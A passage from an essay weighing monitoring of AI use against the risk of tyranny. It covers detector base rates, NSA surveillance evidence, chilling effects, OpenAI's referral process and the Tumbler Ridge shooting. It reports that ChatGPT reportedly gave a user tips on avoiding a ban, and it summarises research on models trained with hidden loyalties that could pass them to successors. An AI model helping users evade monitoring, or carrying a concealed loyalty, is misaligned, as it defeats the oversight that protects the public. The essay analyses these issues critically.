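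Harris also complains that nobody could challenge or review what the machine does. Persson and Savulescu suggest that an elected assembly could review it regularly, but some acts would stay on the forbidden list permanently, and if members were about to vote to remove one, the machine would interfere with their decision. Limits on what a majority may do are not unusual. Germany's constitution, for example, forbids amendments that would abandon its protection of human dignity. But German judges enforce that limit openly, and citizens can argue with them. A machine that quietly changed legislators' minds would have a power over them that no court has.

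Monitoring people is much less drastic than changing their minds, and Harris's argument barely applies to it. In Bostrom's Panopticon, a person can still decide to release a virus and begin to prepare it. The police then stop the attempt, but the person is as guilty as any other attempted murderer. Harris himself praises Jasper Schuringa, a passenger who in December 2009 overpowered a man trying to blow up an airliner with 290 people on board. Schuringa stopped the bomber from succeeding but left him able to make moral choices, and Harris does not suggest that anyone's virtue suffered.

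The argument that people need the freedom to do wrong is stronger against monitoring that catches small offences than against monitoring for mass murder. Most people are never tempted to commit mass murder, but they are often tempted to lie, cheat or break a promise. If they knew they would always be caught, they would have little opportunity to find out whether they would be honest when no one was watching.

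### Checking for one thing without seeing the rest

A bomb-sniffing dog can show that a suitcase contains no explosives without revealing what else is in it. Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, use this example to explain structured transparency, which means arranging in advance who may learn what, when they may learn it and what they may do with it. They describe three problems that make this difficult:

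- Once you give someone a copy of your information, you can't easily control what they do with it.
- Information comes in bundles. To prove that you are old enough to enter a bar, you show a driving licence that also carries your name and address.
- Someone has to oversee the people who handle the information. The overseer then sees it too, and somebody has to oversee the overseer.

Cryptography can help with the last two problems. A digital licence could prove that its holder is over 18 and reveal nothing else, and an auditor could confirm that a computer had run the right test without seeing the data it tested. Nothing fully solves the copying problem, because people can remember or photograph what they have read.

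Suppose a law required every computer capable of running a powerful AI model to include a detector for one thing, detailed work on making certain listed viruses more contagious. A novelist is at home using a model to plan a thriller about an engineered epidemic, and pastes in several pages of real laboratory methods to make the villain convincing. A system built from the five components that Trask and colleagues describe could deal with the resulting alert like this:

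1. The detector runs on the novelist's own computer, so the conversation does not go to anyone else (input privacy).
2. When the detector finds a match, it sends only a case number and the name of the virus. The recipient can't work out who the novelist is or what else they wrote (output privacy).
3. A digital signature shows that the alert came from a genuine detector, so an enemy of the novelist could not have forged it (input verification).
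4. An independent auditor confirms that the detector looked for the listed viruses and nothing else, without reading the conversation (output verification).
5. The flagged pages stay encrypted unless three of five separate bodies agree to open them. These might be the police, a court, a parliamentary committee, a privacy regulator and a panel of randomly chosen citizens (flow governance).
6. Three of them agree. An investigator reads the pages, sees that they belong to a novel, and closes the case. The system tells the novelist what the investigator read and why, and deletes the copy.

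If the pages had described a real plan, the investigator could have asked the same bodies to reveal the person's name and location.

Some invented numbers show what the fifth step adds. Suppose each body has an independent 10% chance of agreeing to open pages that it shouldn't. If one body could act alone, the chance of an improper search would be 10%. The chance that at least three of the five would agree is:

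10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.9%

The arrangement is also fairly reliable in an emergency. If each body has a 90% chance of answering within an hour, there is a 99.1% chance that at least three will. But both results depend on the bodies being independent. If one party appoints the members of all five, the chance of an improper search could be close to 10% again.

This design largely answers Königs's worry about human access, since one investigator has read a few pages and nobody has read anything else. It also reduces domination, because no single official can open the novelist's files. It does less to answer an objection based on Munch's account, because the detector still looks for evidence about someone nobody had reason to suspect. But the inquiry is very narrow, and many people who would hate a stranger searching their luggage don't mind walking past a sniffer dog.

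The detector also has to be compulsory, because an attacker would remove it if that were allowed. The government would therefore have to forbid people to own a powerful computer without one. People who want full control of their own machines would lose negative liberty, even if the detector never sent an alert. Somebody also has to choose the list of viruses, and a detector for forbidden political pamphlets could use the same cryptography. Trask and colleagues warn that these techniques could enforce a bad purpose as precisely as a good one, and say that people should always ask for whom an arrangement is ideal.

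### Letting everyone watch the watchers

The science fiction writer David Brin proposed almost the opposite solution in *The Transparent Society* (1998). He imagined two cities with cameras on every street. In one, only the police can see the pictures, while in the other, any citizen can look through any camera, including those inside police headquarters. Brin thought cameras would spread no matter what people wanted, and that citizens would be freer in the second city because they could hold the powerful to account.

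The security expert Bruce Schneier objected in 2008 that being able to watch each other doesn't make people equal. If a police officer demands your identification, you gain very little by seeing the officer's, because only the officer has the power to arrest. The more powerful side can do more with the same information. Schneier therefore wanted more openness for governments and more privacy for citizens.

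Schneier's objection is convincing against full mutual visibility, which would also greatly increase the harm that Königs worries about. Neighbours, employers and former partners could read the novelist's conversation, and most of them have no duty to keep it secret. But Brin's idea works well if it applies only to officials. In the example above, the government could publish how many alerts the detector sent, how often each body agreed to open them and how many turned out to be real. Citizens would then know if the system had begun to search far more people than its supporters had promised. This answers the objection that a watcher can use its power secretly, without further reducing the novelist's privacy. It helps only if citizens can also act on what they learn, such as by suing the officials or voting them out.

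### What a guarantee could cover

Nielsen's idea of "provably beneficial surveillance" addresses the worry that these protections might not last. Such surveillance would detect catastrophic threats without reducing people's liberties, which would include many kinds of privacy and the ability to develop most science and technology. No mathematical proof can cover the real world, so Nielsen uses "provable" to mean very strong guarantees, with mathematical proof where possible and equally strong safeguards elsewhere.

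He is encouraged by how little harm some existing surveillance seems to do. Apple knows far more about him than the East German secret police, the Stasi, knew about the typical citizen, and he thinks Apple rarely abuses this. He doesn't offer Apple as a model, and he notes that it has no power of life and death over him. That difference matters because a system able to stop mass murderers needs the power to send armed officers to people's homes. Apple's good record is therefore weak evidence of how such a system would behave.

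Engineers could provide part of Nielsen's guarantee by proving that a particular detector sends only a case number and the name of a virus, but nobody could prove that the next legislature will leave the list of viruses alone. The designers could make the list permanent, as Persson and Savulescu would with the worst crimes, but then citizens would live under a power they could not change even if it was mistaken. If citizens can change the list, a frightened majority could add political groups to it, and a complacent one could switch the detector off just before somebody made a dangerous virus. A society that wants to remain free from domination has to let its citizens make such changes, so it can't also guarantee that the monitoring will always protect it.

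## What monitoring catches, misses and discourages

A monitoring system protects citizens only if it can pick out the few people planning an attack, however well citizens control it. This is harder than the software's accuracy may suggest, because almost everyone it checks is innocent.

### Looking for one person in a million

Suppose an AI company has one billion users, and 1,000 of them are planning an attack. The company builds a detector that catches 99% of plotters and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else. In a year, it flags:

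- 1,000 × 0.99 = 990 plotters
- 999,999,000 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000,000 innocent people

The detector is right about 99.9% of users, yet a person it flags has only about a one-in-1,000 chance of being a plotter. Psychologists call confusing these two figures the base-rate fallacy. If the police arrested everyone the detector flagged, they would arrest about ten times as many innocent people per plotter as under Bostrom's imagined policy of locking people up on weak evidence.

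An error rate of 0.1% per person is also optimistic. Suppose the detector checks each conversation separately and wrongly flags one innocent conversation in 1,000. Someone who has 300 conversations a year then has a 26% chance (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰) of being flagged at least once, so the company would flag about 260 million innocent people. It could wait for several flags before acting, but it would then miss a plotter who mentioned the plan only once.

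Further screening can remove most of the false alarms. Suppose human reviewers read every flagged conversation, dismiss 99% of the innocent people and pass on 90% of the plotters. Specialists then investigate whoever is left, with the same accuracy.

| Stage | Plotters left | Innocent people left | Chance that a person left is a plotter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 1,000 | 999,999,000 | 0.0001% |
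| After the detector | 990 | 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| After human review | 891 | 10,000 | 8% |
| After investigation | 802 | 100 | 89% |

A large company could easily afford this. If each review took ten minutes, a million reviews would occupy about 90 full-time staff.

But the table's figures depend on each stage being able to correct the mistakes of the one before. A novelist's attack plan that fooled the detector may also fool the reviewer, since both read the same words. If 5,000 of the innocent people had written something that no reader could distinguish from a real plan, they would all reach the end of the process and outnumber the plotters by about six to one. To clear them, investigators would need information from outside the conversation, such as whether the person had bought a weapon. Getting it might mean questioning the novelist's family or sending police to the novelist's home.

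Screening also can't recover the ten plotters whom the detector missed, and in this example it loses another 188. The company couldn't be sure that its detector caught 99% of plotters either, because real plotters are so rare that engineers have few examples to test it on, and the ones it misses don't usually come forward. If only ten users were plotting, the detector would find nearly all of them and still flag a million innocent people.

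Detectors work much better when they look for something common and distinctive. OpenAI uses hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known files. A match with a known image of child abuse is strong evidence of a crime, because possessing the image is illegal. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* records 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026 to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for reports of such material. Hash-matching can't identify a new plan for violence, because there is no known file to compare it with, and many people who write about violence will never commit any.

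### What mass surveillance has achieved

Governments have tried monitoring on this scale. For years the US National Security Agency (NSA) collected records of Americans' telephone calls in bulk. The records contained the numbers, times and lengths of calls, but not what people said. After Edward Snowden revealed the programme in 2013, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, investigated it.

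The board reported in January 2014 that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme "made a concrete difference in the outcome of a counter-terrorism investigation" (ABA Journal, *NSA phone records collection program is illegal and ineffective*). It also found no instance in which the programme had directly helped to discover an unknown plot or disrupt an attack (Common Dreams, 2014). Three of the five members supported the report's conclusions and two disagreed. In the one case where the majority thought the programme might have identified an unknown suspect, the man had sent money to a militant group in Somalia and wasn't planning an attack. The majority recommended ending the programme, and Congress stopped the bulk collection in 2015.

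A supporter of monitoring could reply that a count of foiled plots leaves out attackers who gave up because they feared being caught. That is a fair point about surveillance in general, but this programme was secret, so it can't have deterred many people. A better reply is that telephone records reveal little about what anyone intends, while people tell an AI model far more, so a system that read those conversations might succeed where the telephone programme failed.

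The best evidence that surveillance can stop attacks comes from another NSA programme, which collects the communications of targeted foreigners abroad. In July 2014 the same board credited it with the first lead in about 30 cases involving previously unknown terrorists or plots. In 2009, for example, the NSA was monitoring an email address used by an al-Qaeda contact in Pakistan when Najibullah Zazi, who lived in Colorado, wrote to it for help with a bomb recipe. The FBI followed him, and he later pleaded guilty to planning to bomb the New York subway.

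The arithmetic helps explain the difference. Very few telephone users are terrorists, but a person who asks al-Qaeda for help with a bomb probably is one. Investigators who start with a suspect and trace that person's contacts are searching a small group in which plotters are fairly common. This supports monitoring suspects closely much more than monitoring everybody, but monitoring suspects is little help against a lone attacker with no suspicious contacts.

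### What people stop reading and saying

Monitoring can also affect people it never flags, because they may stay away from innocent subjects to avoid looking suspicious. Researchers call this a chilling effect. It is hard to measure because nobody records the questions people decide not to ask.

*Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) examines whether news of government surveillance deterred people from reading terrorism-related Wikipedia articles. Penney selected 48 articles matching terrorism-related keywords that the US Department of Homeland Security had used to monitor the media, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack", and compared their monthly traffic before and after June 2013, when newspapers published Snowden's revelations. The data ran from January 2012 to August 2014 and covered more than 81 million page views.

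Average traffic fell 19%, from about 2.78 million views a month to 2.25 million. Penney also fitted trend lines to the two periods, to separate a sudden drop from gradual changes. He left out the article on Hamas because its traffic had soared during two wars in Gaza. The other 47 articles immediately lost about 694,000 monthly views, or 24% of their May traffic. They had been gaining about 41,000 views each month, but after June they began losing 26,000 a month.

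Total traffic to English Wikipedia fell by about 15% at the same time. If this drop affected the terrorism articles equally, only about nine percentage points of their drop would need another explanation. But Wikipedia's total traffic soon began to grow again, while traffic to the terrorism articles kept falling. Penney also examined a group of articles about domestic security agencies and found no clear drop after removing outliers and correcting for the tendency of neighbouring months to have similar traffic.

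Both comparisons suggest that the revelations had some effect, but Penney had no group of readers whom the news could not have reached. He also couldn't tell which countries the readers lived in or whether they found the same information elsewhere. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 probably sent many people to articles about terrorism, so part of the later fall may just be the end of that interest. When Penney asked 415 internet users how likely they would be to avoid these topics if they knew the government was monitoring people online, the average answer was 2.62, slightly below the midpoint of a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely).

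Marthews and Tucker (2014), in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, used Google data on 282 search terms in eleven countries and had people rate how sensitive each term was. Penney reports that they found searches for privacy-sensitive terms fell by about 5% after June 2013. In Wittes's *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance* (2014), Tucker acknowledged many reasons to expect no effect, including that people might not be very interested in the news. Marthews and Tucker's study makes it less likely that Penney's result is peculiar to Wikipedia. But both studies depend on the same event, so anything else that changed public interest in these subjects that summer could have affected both.

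An experiment can avoid this problem by choosing at random who feels watched. The communication researcher Elizabeth Stoycheff did this with 255 people in *Under Surveillance* (2016). She reminded some of them that the government might be monitoring what they did online, then showed them all an invented Facebook post about American air strikes on Islamic State. Among people who thought such surveillance was justified, the reminder still made those who believed they held a minority opinion less willing to comment on the post or share it. Stoycheff measured what people said they would do about one invented post, so the size of the effect in ordinary life is uncertain.

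All three studies are about ten years old or more, and none involved a chatbot. The effect on AI users could be larger, because a search for "dirty bomb" reveals only a topic, while a conversation may reveal why the person is interested. It could also be smaller if people think of the model as a confidant and forget about the company behind it. Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT even though OpenAI monitors it, but they may still avoid some questions they would like to ask.

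A slight deterrent effect would add up across many users. If monitoring stopped 5% of a billion users from asking one honest question a year, 50 million questions would go unasked annually. Most would not matter much, but some would have come from people with an embarrassing symptom or a violent partner.

Monitoring could discourage people who are frightened by their own violent thoughts from talking about them, and their silence could make everyone less safe. After the Supreme Court of California decided the *Tarasoff* case in 1976, many American states required therapists to act if a patient seriously threatened somebody. The economist Griffin Edwards compared states with different rules and estimated in 2014 that mandatory duties to warn had increased homicides by about 5%. Patients may have stopped confiding in their therapists, or therapists may have avoided dangerous patients. This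 is only one study, and a patient's relationship with a therapist differs from a user's with an AI system, but it is a reason not to assume that more reporting always reduces violence.

### How OpenAI monitors conversations

The process OpenAI describes in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) resembles the stages in the table. Software scans what users write and how they behave. When it flags something, trained staff read the conversation in context and look for patterns in the user's behaviour. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for a deeper investigation. After a ban, the company may close the person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. Users can appeal.

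OpenAI tells the police when it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases, and a user can meet the standard without naming a target, a weapon or a date. This flexibility makes sense because few people write out a complete plan, but it also increases the number of innocent people the company might report.

OpenAI made more than 200 law enforcement referrals between July and September 2026. At that pace it would make about 800 a year, close to the 902 people left at the end of the table. If it has a billion users, that is less than one referral per million users. But Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that OpenAI didn't say how many referrals led to arrests or how the total compared with earlier quarters. Outsiders can't tell whether most of these people were dangerous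 or hardly any were.

OpenAI says its referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo found that OpenAI supported this claim with links to two news reports. One was about a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other was about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil, whom the authorities accused of spending two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told the Brazilian government. Brazil held the man for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son.

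If the accusation is true, OpenAI may have saved a child's life. The man denies guilt, and his lawyer objects that OpenAI gave investigators his messages without ChatGPT's replies. That would be a serious omission, because the meaning of "yes, do that" depends on whether ChatGPT had just proposed calling a doctor or buying a gun. If he is innocent, a false alarm took away his freedom for 54 days, which is a far greater harm than any other the monitoring does to an individual user.

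Police can also ask OpenAI for information. Under a policy in force since January 1, 2026, OpenAI (2026) discloses user data to governments only in response to valid legal process, or when it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. These requests more than doubled in six months.

| Government requests to OpenAI | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
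| For data other than the content of conversations | 224 | 620 |
| For content | 75 | 146 |
| In an emergency | 10 | 28 |

In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data for 62 of the 75 content requests, but only one of the ten emergency requests. These figures are tiny compared with the number of users. Such requests are also closer to ordinary police work than scanning is, because they usually begin with a case the police are already investigating. But police can request only what a company has kept, so the longer companies store conversations to detect misuse, the more data police can request.

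### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before committing suicide, according to the police account in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI had banned the attacker from ChatGPT in June 2025 and had not told the police.

OpenAI's automated scan detected the account, and human reviewers considered both a ban and a police referral, according to a letter to Canada's AI minister from OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026). The reviewers banned the account for breaking OpenAI's rules but saw no "credible and imminent planning". ARY News' *OpenAI banned Canada shooting suspect months before attack* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, says that the conversations described violent scenarios and that employees discussed whether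 to report them.

OpenAI has since said that under its newer rules it would have called the police. Judging the original decision fairly also means considering everyone else who had written similar things. If reviewers saw 1,000 such accounts a year and one belonged to a future killer, under a rule that required reporting the killer, OpenAI would also have reported 999 other people to the police. OpenAI hasn't published how many such accounts its reviewers see, and no one knows whether the police would have found grounds to act eight months before the attack.

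The case exposes two weaknesses that don't depend on hindsight. A banned user can open another account, and the company then loses sight of someone it had reason to worry about. The attacker had a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police released the attacker's name. O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI had begun to loosen its criteria for referrals several months before the letter. If it had then rechecked the accounts it had already banned, it might well have reported the attacker's in time.

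After meeting Canadian ministers, OpenAI promised a direct contact for the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular checks on how sensitive its automated systems are. In September reporters published some of the attacker's conversations. MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026) says ChatGPT reportedly gave the attacker tips on how to avoid another ban. If so, ChatGPT helped a user evade the monitoring that OpenAI relied on. The Canadian government said the report raised "serious questions" about OpenAI (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*).

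OpenAI announced more changes on October 30. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation when a user seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this happens repeatedly. Teenagers will no longer get practical information about weapons, even if nothing suggests they intend harm. ChatGPT will give all users less detail about past mass attacks, whatever their reason for asking and even if the information is available elsewhere online.

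These limits show how difficulties with monitoring can lead to broader restrictions. OpenAI can't reliably distinguish a historian of school shootings from someone planning one, so it gives both less information. Because both can look elsewhere, the benefit is uncertain. The limits may do the most good with a teenager who is becoming obsessed with past killers and wouldn't search very hard.

OpenAI has also promised a public safety report every six months, starting in early 2027. The most useful figures would be how many people it reported, how many of them turned out to be dangerous, and how many attackers it missed. Outsiders currently have to rely largely on the company's own account. The day OpenAI announced the report, The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reported that the company had gone to court to challenge an order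 from British Columbia's privacy commissioner for documents related to the attack.

### Models that no company can monitor

Companies can't monitor people who run open-weight models on their own computers. In the original example, suppose 300 of the 1,000 plotters switch to such a model. The detector then catches at most 693 plotters but flags about as many innocent people as before. The plotters who switch are also likely to be the more careful and technically skilled ones, who are probably more dangerous than the rest. Monitoring is therefore better at catching impulsive people, such as someone who confides in ChatGPT during a crisis, than at catching the patient expert, who is the most frightening figure under Bostrom's argument.

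Police may still catch an attacker who uses a local model, for instance through a suspicious purchase or a tip from a friend, and can then search the computer with a warrant. A government could monitor the conversations by requiring detectors like the one on the novelist's computer, but if the detectors looked for more than a few viruses, honest users would lose a private way to ask sensitive questions. Someone can use a local model to ask about an illness or an abusive partner without a company reading the conversation, and that option becomes more valuable as companies monitor their own products more closely.

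## Whether restrictions create a greater danger from those who enforce them

A police force that could stop anyone from secretly making a germ could also stop anyone from secretly organising a strike or passing documents to a newspaper. Bostrom calls this danger "turnkey totalitarianism". He quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who in 2013 imagined compulsory cameras in every home that the police could switch on only with a warrant. The police might respect the law for many years, but the cameras would be hard to remove, and one panicked or malicious government could turn them against the public.

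The vulnerable world hypothesis does not require the people who enforce restrictions to be good. Bostrom writes that, as far as the hypothesis is concerned, it would in theory be enough if one superpower became so dominant that it could impose order on the world in an emergency. A dictator has as much reason as a parliament to prevent an engineered epidemic, so a system could prevent epidemics as its designers promised and still leave nobody free.

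American history gives some support to Bostrom's reply that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a crisis. Congress passed the Patriot Act within seven weeks of the attacks of September 11, 2001, and the government began collecting Americans' telephone records in secret. But the reply works only if a crisis is fairly likely. If a system built in a panic has a 20% chance of ending in tyranny and a carefully built one has a 5% chance, building the careful one now reduces the danger only if there is more than a 25% chance that people would otherwise build one in a panic, since a quarter of 20% is 5%.

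Those numbers also depend on the system keeping its safeguards. Frightened legislators could repeal them quickly, and the cameras would already be in place.

### The people a ruler used to need

Rulers have always depended on other people to carry out their orders, and those people sometimes refuse. On October 9, 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against the East German government. Armed police and soldiers stood ready but did not fire, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later. When Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

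Surveillance needed people too. In 1989 the Stasi had about 91,000 employees and roughly 180,000 informants, together about one for every 60 East Germans. At that ratio, watching 340 million Americans would take more than five million people, any of whom might be lazy, sympathetic or willing to talk to a journalist.

A language model could do much of that work very cheaply. Suppose a person speaks 16,000 words a day, which is about 21,000 tokens, and a small model charges ten cents to read a million tokens. Reading everything that person said in a year would cost:

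21,000 × 365 × $0.10 ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ $0.77

For all Americans, that comes to about $260 million a year, while the United States spends around $100 billion a year on intelligence. Recording and transcribing the speech would cost more, but reading it used to be the part that no government could afford.

False alarms are a much smaller problem for a dictator looking for critics than for someone trying to find terrorists this way. If 5% of the population opposes the government, and the detector in the earlier example identifies them as reliably as it did plotters, about 98% of the people it flags will be real opponents. A dictator who mainly wants to frighten people may not mind that the other 2% are flagged by mistake.

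*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how a small group could use AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. It has three main concerns:

- A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey the leader instead of the law.
- Somebody at an AI company could train a model to serve them secretly. If that model then helped to build its successors, it might pass the hidden loyalty on.
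- A few people could have sole access to systems that are far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or designing weapons.

Proposed safeguards against using AI to seize power include requiring military AI to refuse illegal orders, checking models for hidden loyalties, and sharing the strongest abilities among several independent bodies. Tiered access increases the danger of such a seizure because it deliberately gives a few people abilities that others lack. The size of the increase depends on who those people are. Fifty competing companies are less likely to seize power together than a single agency with the only copy of a model is to seize it alone.

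Nobody has yet carried out an AI-enabled coup, and armies still need people to hold a street or guard a prison. Software that reads and sorts information is a much more immediate danger than software that replaces soldiers.

An AI model might also refuse, as the KGB unit did. In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to see itself as one of the "many hands" that an illegitimate seizure of power has always needed, and to withhold its help. Such a refusal could matter because millions of copies of the model would refuse at once. But a model's developer chooses what it will refuse and can retrain it, whereas soldiers already have consciences when they join. A ruler whose model refused could also buy a different one.

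### AI in state surveillance

Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published in November 2026, examines how intelligence agencies use AI, mainly in Britain. The campaign group found that the agencies appear to use it to make sense of huge quantities of public and private data. The tools can probably analyse people's sentiments, map their relationships, predict their movements and identify targets. Britain exempts its agencies from many of its rules on AI. The group had to rely on leaks, procurement notices and officials' public remarks, so its findings about what the agencies do are tentative, though its finding that they disclose little is firmer.

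Secrecy also hides failures. In *Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D*, Guariglia (2026) told Congress on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that secrecy prevents lawmakers and the public from learning when a model has made a mistake. Someone whom an intelligence agency's model wrongly links to a terrorist may never learn that this error is why they keep missing flights, whereas a novelist whom ChatGPT's reviewers wrongly ban at least knows about the ban and can appeal.

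US agencies can get a great deal of information without a warrant. They buy some of it from data brokers, which collect and sell records of people's movements, purchases and online activity. They also pick up Americans' messages "incidentally" while spying on foreigners. Scott (2026), in *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data*, warns that the government wants to use AI to analyse both the purchased data and the intercepted messages. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that language models weaken the rules that limit how agencies may use Americans' data collected in bulk abroad. Agencies wrote those rules when their analysts could read only a tiny part of the data.

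In *We’re sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, James Ball (2026), a journalist who reported on Edward Snowden's revelations for the Guardian, recalls that the NSA collected far more than it could analyse. He thinks the shortage of analysts protected people more than the law did. The philosopher Seth Lazar told him that people still enjoy their liberal rights thanks to "the good fortune of incompetence". Ball imagines federal agents using hundreds of AI-run accounts to join protesters' private chat groups, match usernames to real names, and prepare arrests before anyone reaches the street. He stresses that this is hypothetical but says all the necessary technology is already in wide use.

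Some governments are more likely to do such things than others. Privacy International cites reports that the Trump administration used AI to review foreign students' social media accounts and revoke visas. Another Just Security article calls the danger of misuse "not hypothetical". It says the administration has been open about its intention to use its full powers against Americans who oppose its policies. It also says that by designating foreign groups as terrorists, the administration has created openings to investigate Americans who are only remotely connected to them. These are critics' judgments, but safeguards need to work even under a government that people have reason to fear.

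Some of this danger would exist without restrictions, because a government can buy data and analyse it with AI even if every citizen may use any model. Restrictions make tyranny more likely only to the extent that they add to what a government can already do, for example by putting cameras in homes, listing who uses which model, or giving it control over the companies that make the models.

### Government power over AI companies

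The American government's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 is an example of the last of these. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon barred the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon wanted those limits removed, according to beSpacific's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*. The Pentagon threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, or to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk". It then applied the label. CEPA, a foreign policy institute, points out that officials had never before used it against an American company. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight other companies for "lawful operational use" of their AI.

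The government can reasonably argue that elected officials, rather than Anthropic's executives, should decide how the army works. But when a company turns down a contract, the government is still free to buy from somebody else, as the Pentagon did. Punishing the company goes further than taking its business elsewhere. Jennifer Huddleston of the libertarian Cato Institute argued that blacklisting Anthropic would also show other companies what the government was willing to do to them.

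A requirement that surveillance be lawful is also a weak limit if the law already lets agencies buy the data. The Federation of American Scientists' *What exactly does “all lawful use” of AI mean?* (2026) calls this requirement a legal floor, and adds that a company's own limits matter only if enforceable contracts and technical safeguards support them. Tech Policy Press' *AI Firms Can Limit Military Surveillance of Americans. What About Everyone Else?* doubts that companies deep in debt will restrain the military for long. It also notes that even Anthropic objected only to surveillance within the United States.

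In June the government also used export controls against Anthropic, which led the company to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this an unprecedented use of laws meant for transfers of sensitive technology, because the order applied to people who merely used a model. Frazier (2026), in *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, saw it as an exercise of arbitrary power. Lawfare, a legal publication, was less critical because it saw at least a plausible legal framework for the order, which it had not seen for the earlier blacklisting, though the government had not published the order's legal basis.

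According to CEPA, the administration increases the pressure each time Anthropic refuses a request, and EFF also considers the company a target of arbitrary sanctions. The timing fits both this explanation and the government's stated reason, the weakness in Fable's safeguards. Outsiders can't tell which motive mattered more. If a power meant to prevent misuse also lets officials punish a company for refusing to help with surveillance, it is a clear case of domination, even if they never use it that way.

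The system that followed is hard to inspect. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes a de facto licensing scheme for AI models that the administration had still not published by mid-October. Outsiders did not know which models it covered or who could see its terms. In a Cato Institute statement, Juan Londoño objected that companies could join the government's supposedly voluntary testing only by invitation, and that nobody published the results. He had already suggested, in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI* (2026), that the government's approach might be worse than an "FDA for AI". A libertarian would normally treat the FDA, which decides whether new drugs may go on sale, as a warning, but drug companies can at least read its rules and challenge its decisions in court.

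Two papers from October 2026 reach related conclusions from different political traditions. In *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, Londoño (2026) writes that policymakers have moved quickly to restrain AI companies, while the government's power to punish those companies has few clear limits. He thinks this threatens constitutionally protected expression, and that limits on the government are equally urgent. In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, Toh (2026) argues that safeguards must cover risky uses of advanced models "behind closed doors" as well as public releases. Toh wrote the paper for the Brennan Center, a liberal law and policy institute that usually has more faith in regulation.

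Londoño worries that officials could control what companies and their users may say, while Toh worries about powerful models that the public never sees. Someone could share both concerns and still support a strict, published rule against helping anyone make a pandemic virus, as long as the rule also bound government agencies and a court could review how officials applied it.

### Companies that keep the strongest models

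Toh's point also applies to developers. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect the most advanced systems to be used first inside the companies that build them. A developer that considers a model too dangerous for the public may still let its own staff use it to write software, plan strategy or build the next model. If a company with 5,000 employees could run a million copies of a model that did skilled work, it would have a workforce that no rival, journalist or regulator could match.

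Restrictions can increase the danger from AI companies themselves. If a law applies only when a company releases a model, the company can avoid it by keeping the model internal, where outsiders know least about it. Restrictions on customers also may not apply to the company's own staff. When Anthropic limited the use of Fable 5 for AI research, its own researchers could presumably still use the company's best models for that work.

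METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) warns that companies' internal use of AI models could carry unacceptable risks of misuse. METR, which tests AI models, wants companies to disclose dangerous abilities and their policies for managing them, even for models they never release, and to give whistleblowers much stronger protection. It accepts that openness sometimes conflicts with security. Whistleblowers, like soldiers who refuse to fire, can check abuses of power by the people they serve, and a company that automates most of its staff will have fewer of them.

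Companies don't have police forces, so a dominant company is less frightening than a dominant state with the same technology. A company can also check a government, as Anthropic tried to do, and a government can check a company with laws and taxes. People lose most of that protection if the two combine, for instance if the government gets unrestricted models from companies that depend on its licences. The law firm HSF Kramer describes something close to this in *License to Model* (2026), which says the American government wants unfettered access to AI for its own purposes, including warfare, while limiting foreigners' access to the most advanced models.

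### Weighing misuse against tyranny

Both dangers can be put into one inequality. Universal monitoring is worth having only if:

*c* × *r* × *H* > *t* × *T*

Here *c* is the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack, *r* is the share of that risk that monitoring removes, and *H* is how bad the attack would be. The yearly chance of tyranny that monitoring adds is *t*, and *T* is how bad the tyranny would be.

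Suppose the chance of a catastrophic attack is 0.1% a year, and monitoring cuts it by 0.09 percentage points but adds 0.05 points to the yearly chance of tyranny. Monitoring then does more expected harm than good if tyranny would be more than 1.8 times as bad as the attack (0.09 ÷ 0.05). Over a century, monitoring would lower the chance of an attack from about 9.5% to 1% but add about a 5% chance of tyranny.

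Small changes in these invented numbers can reverse the answer.

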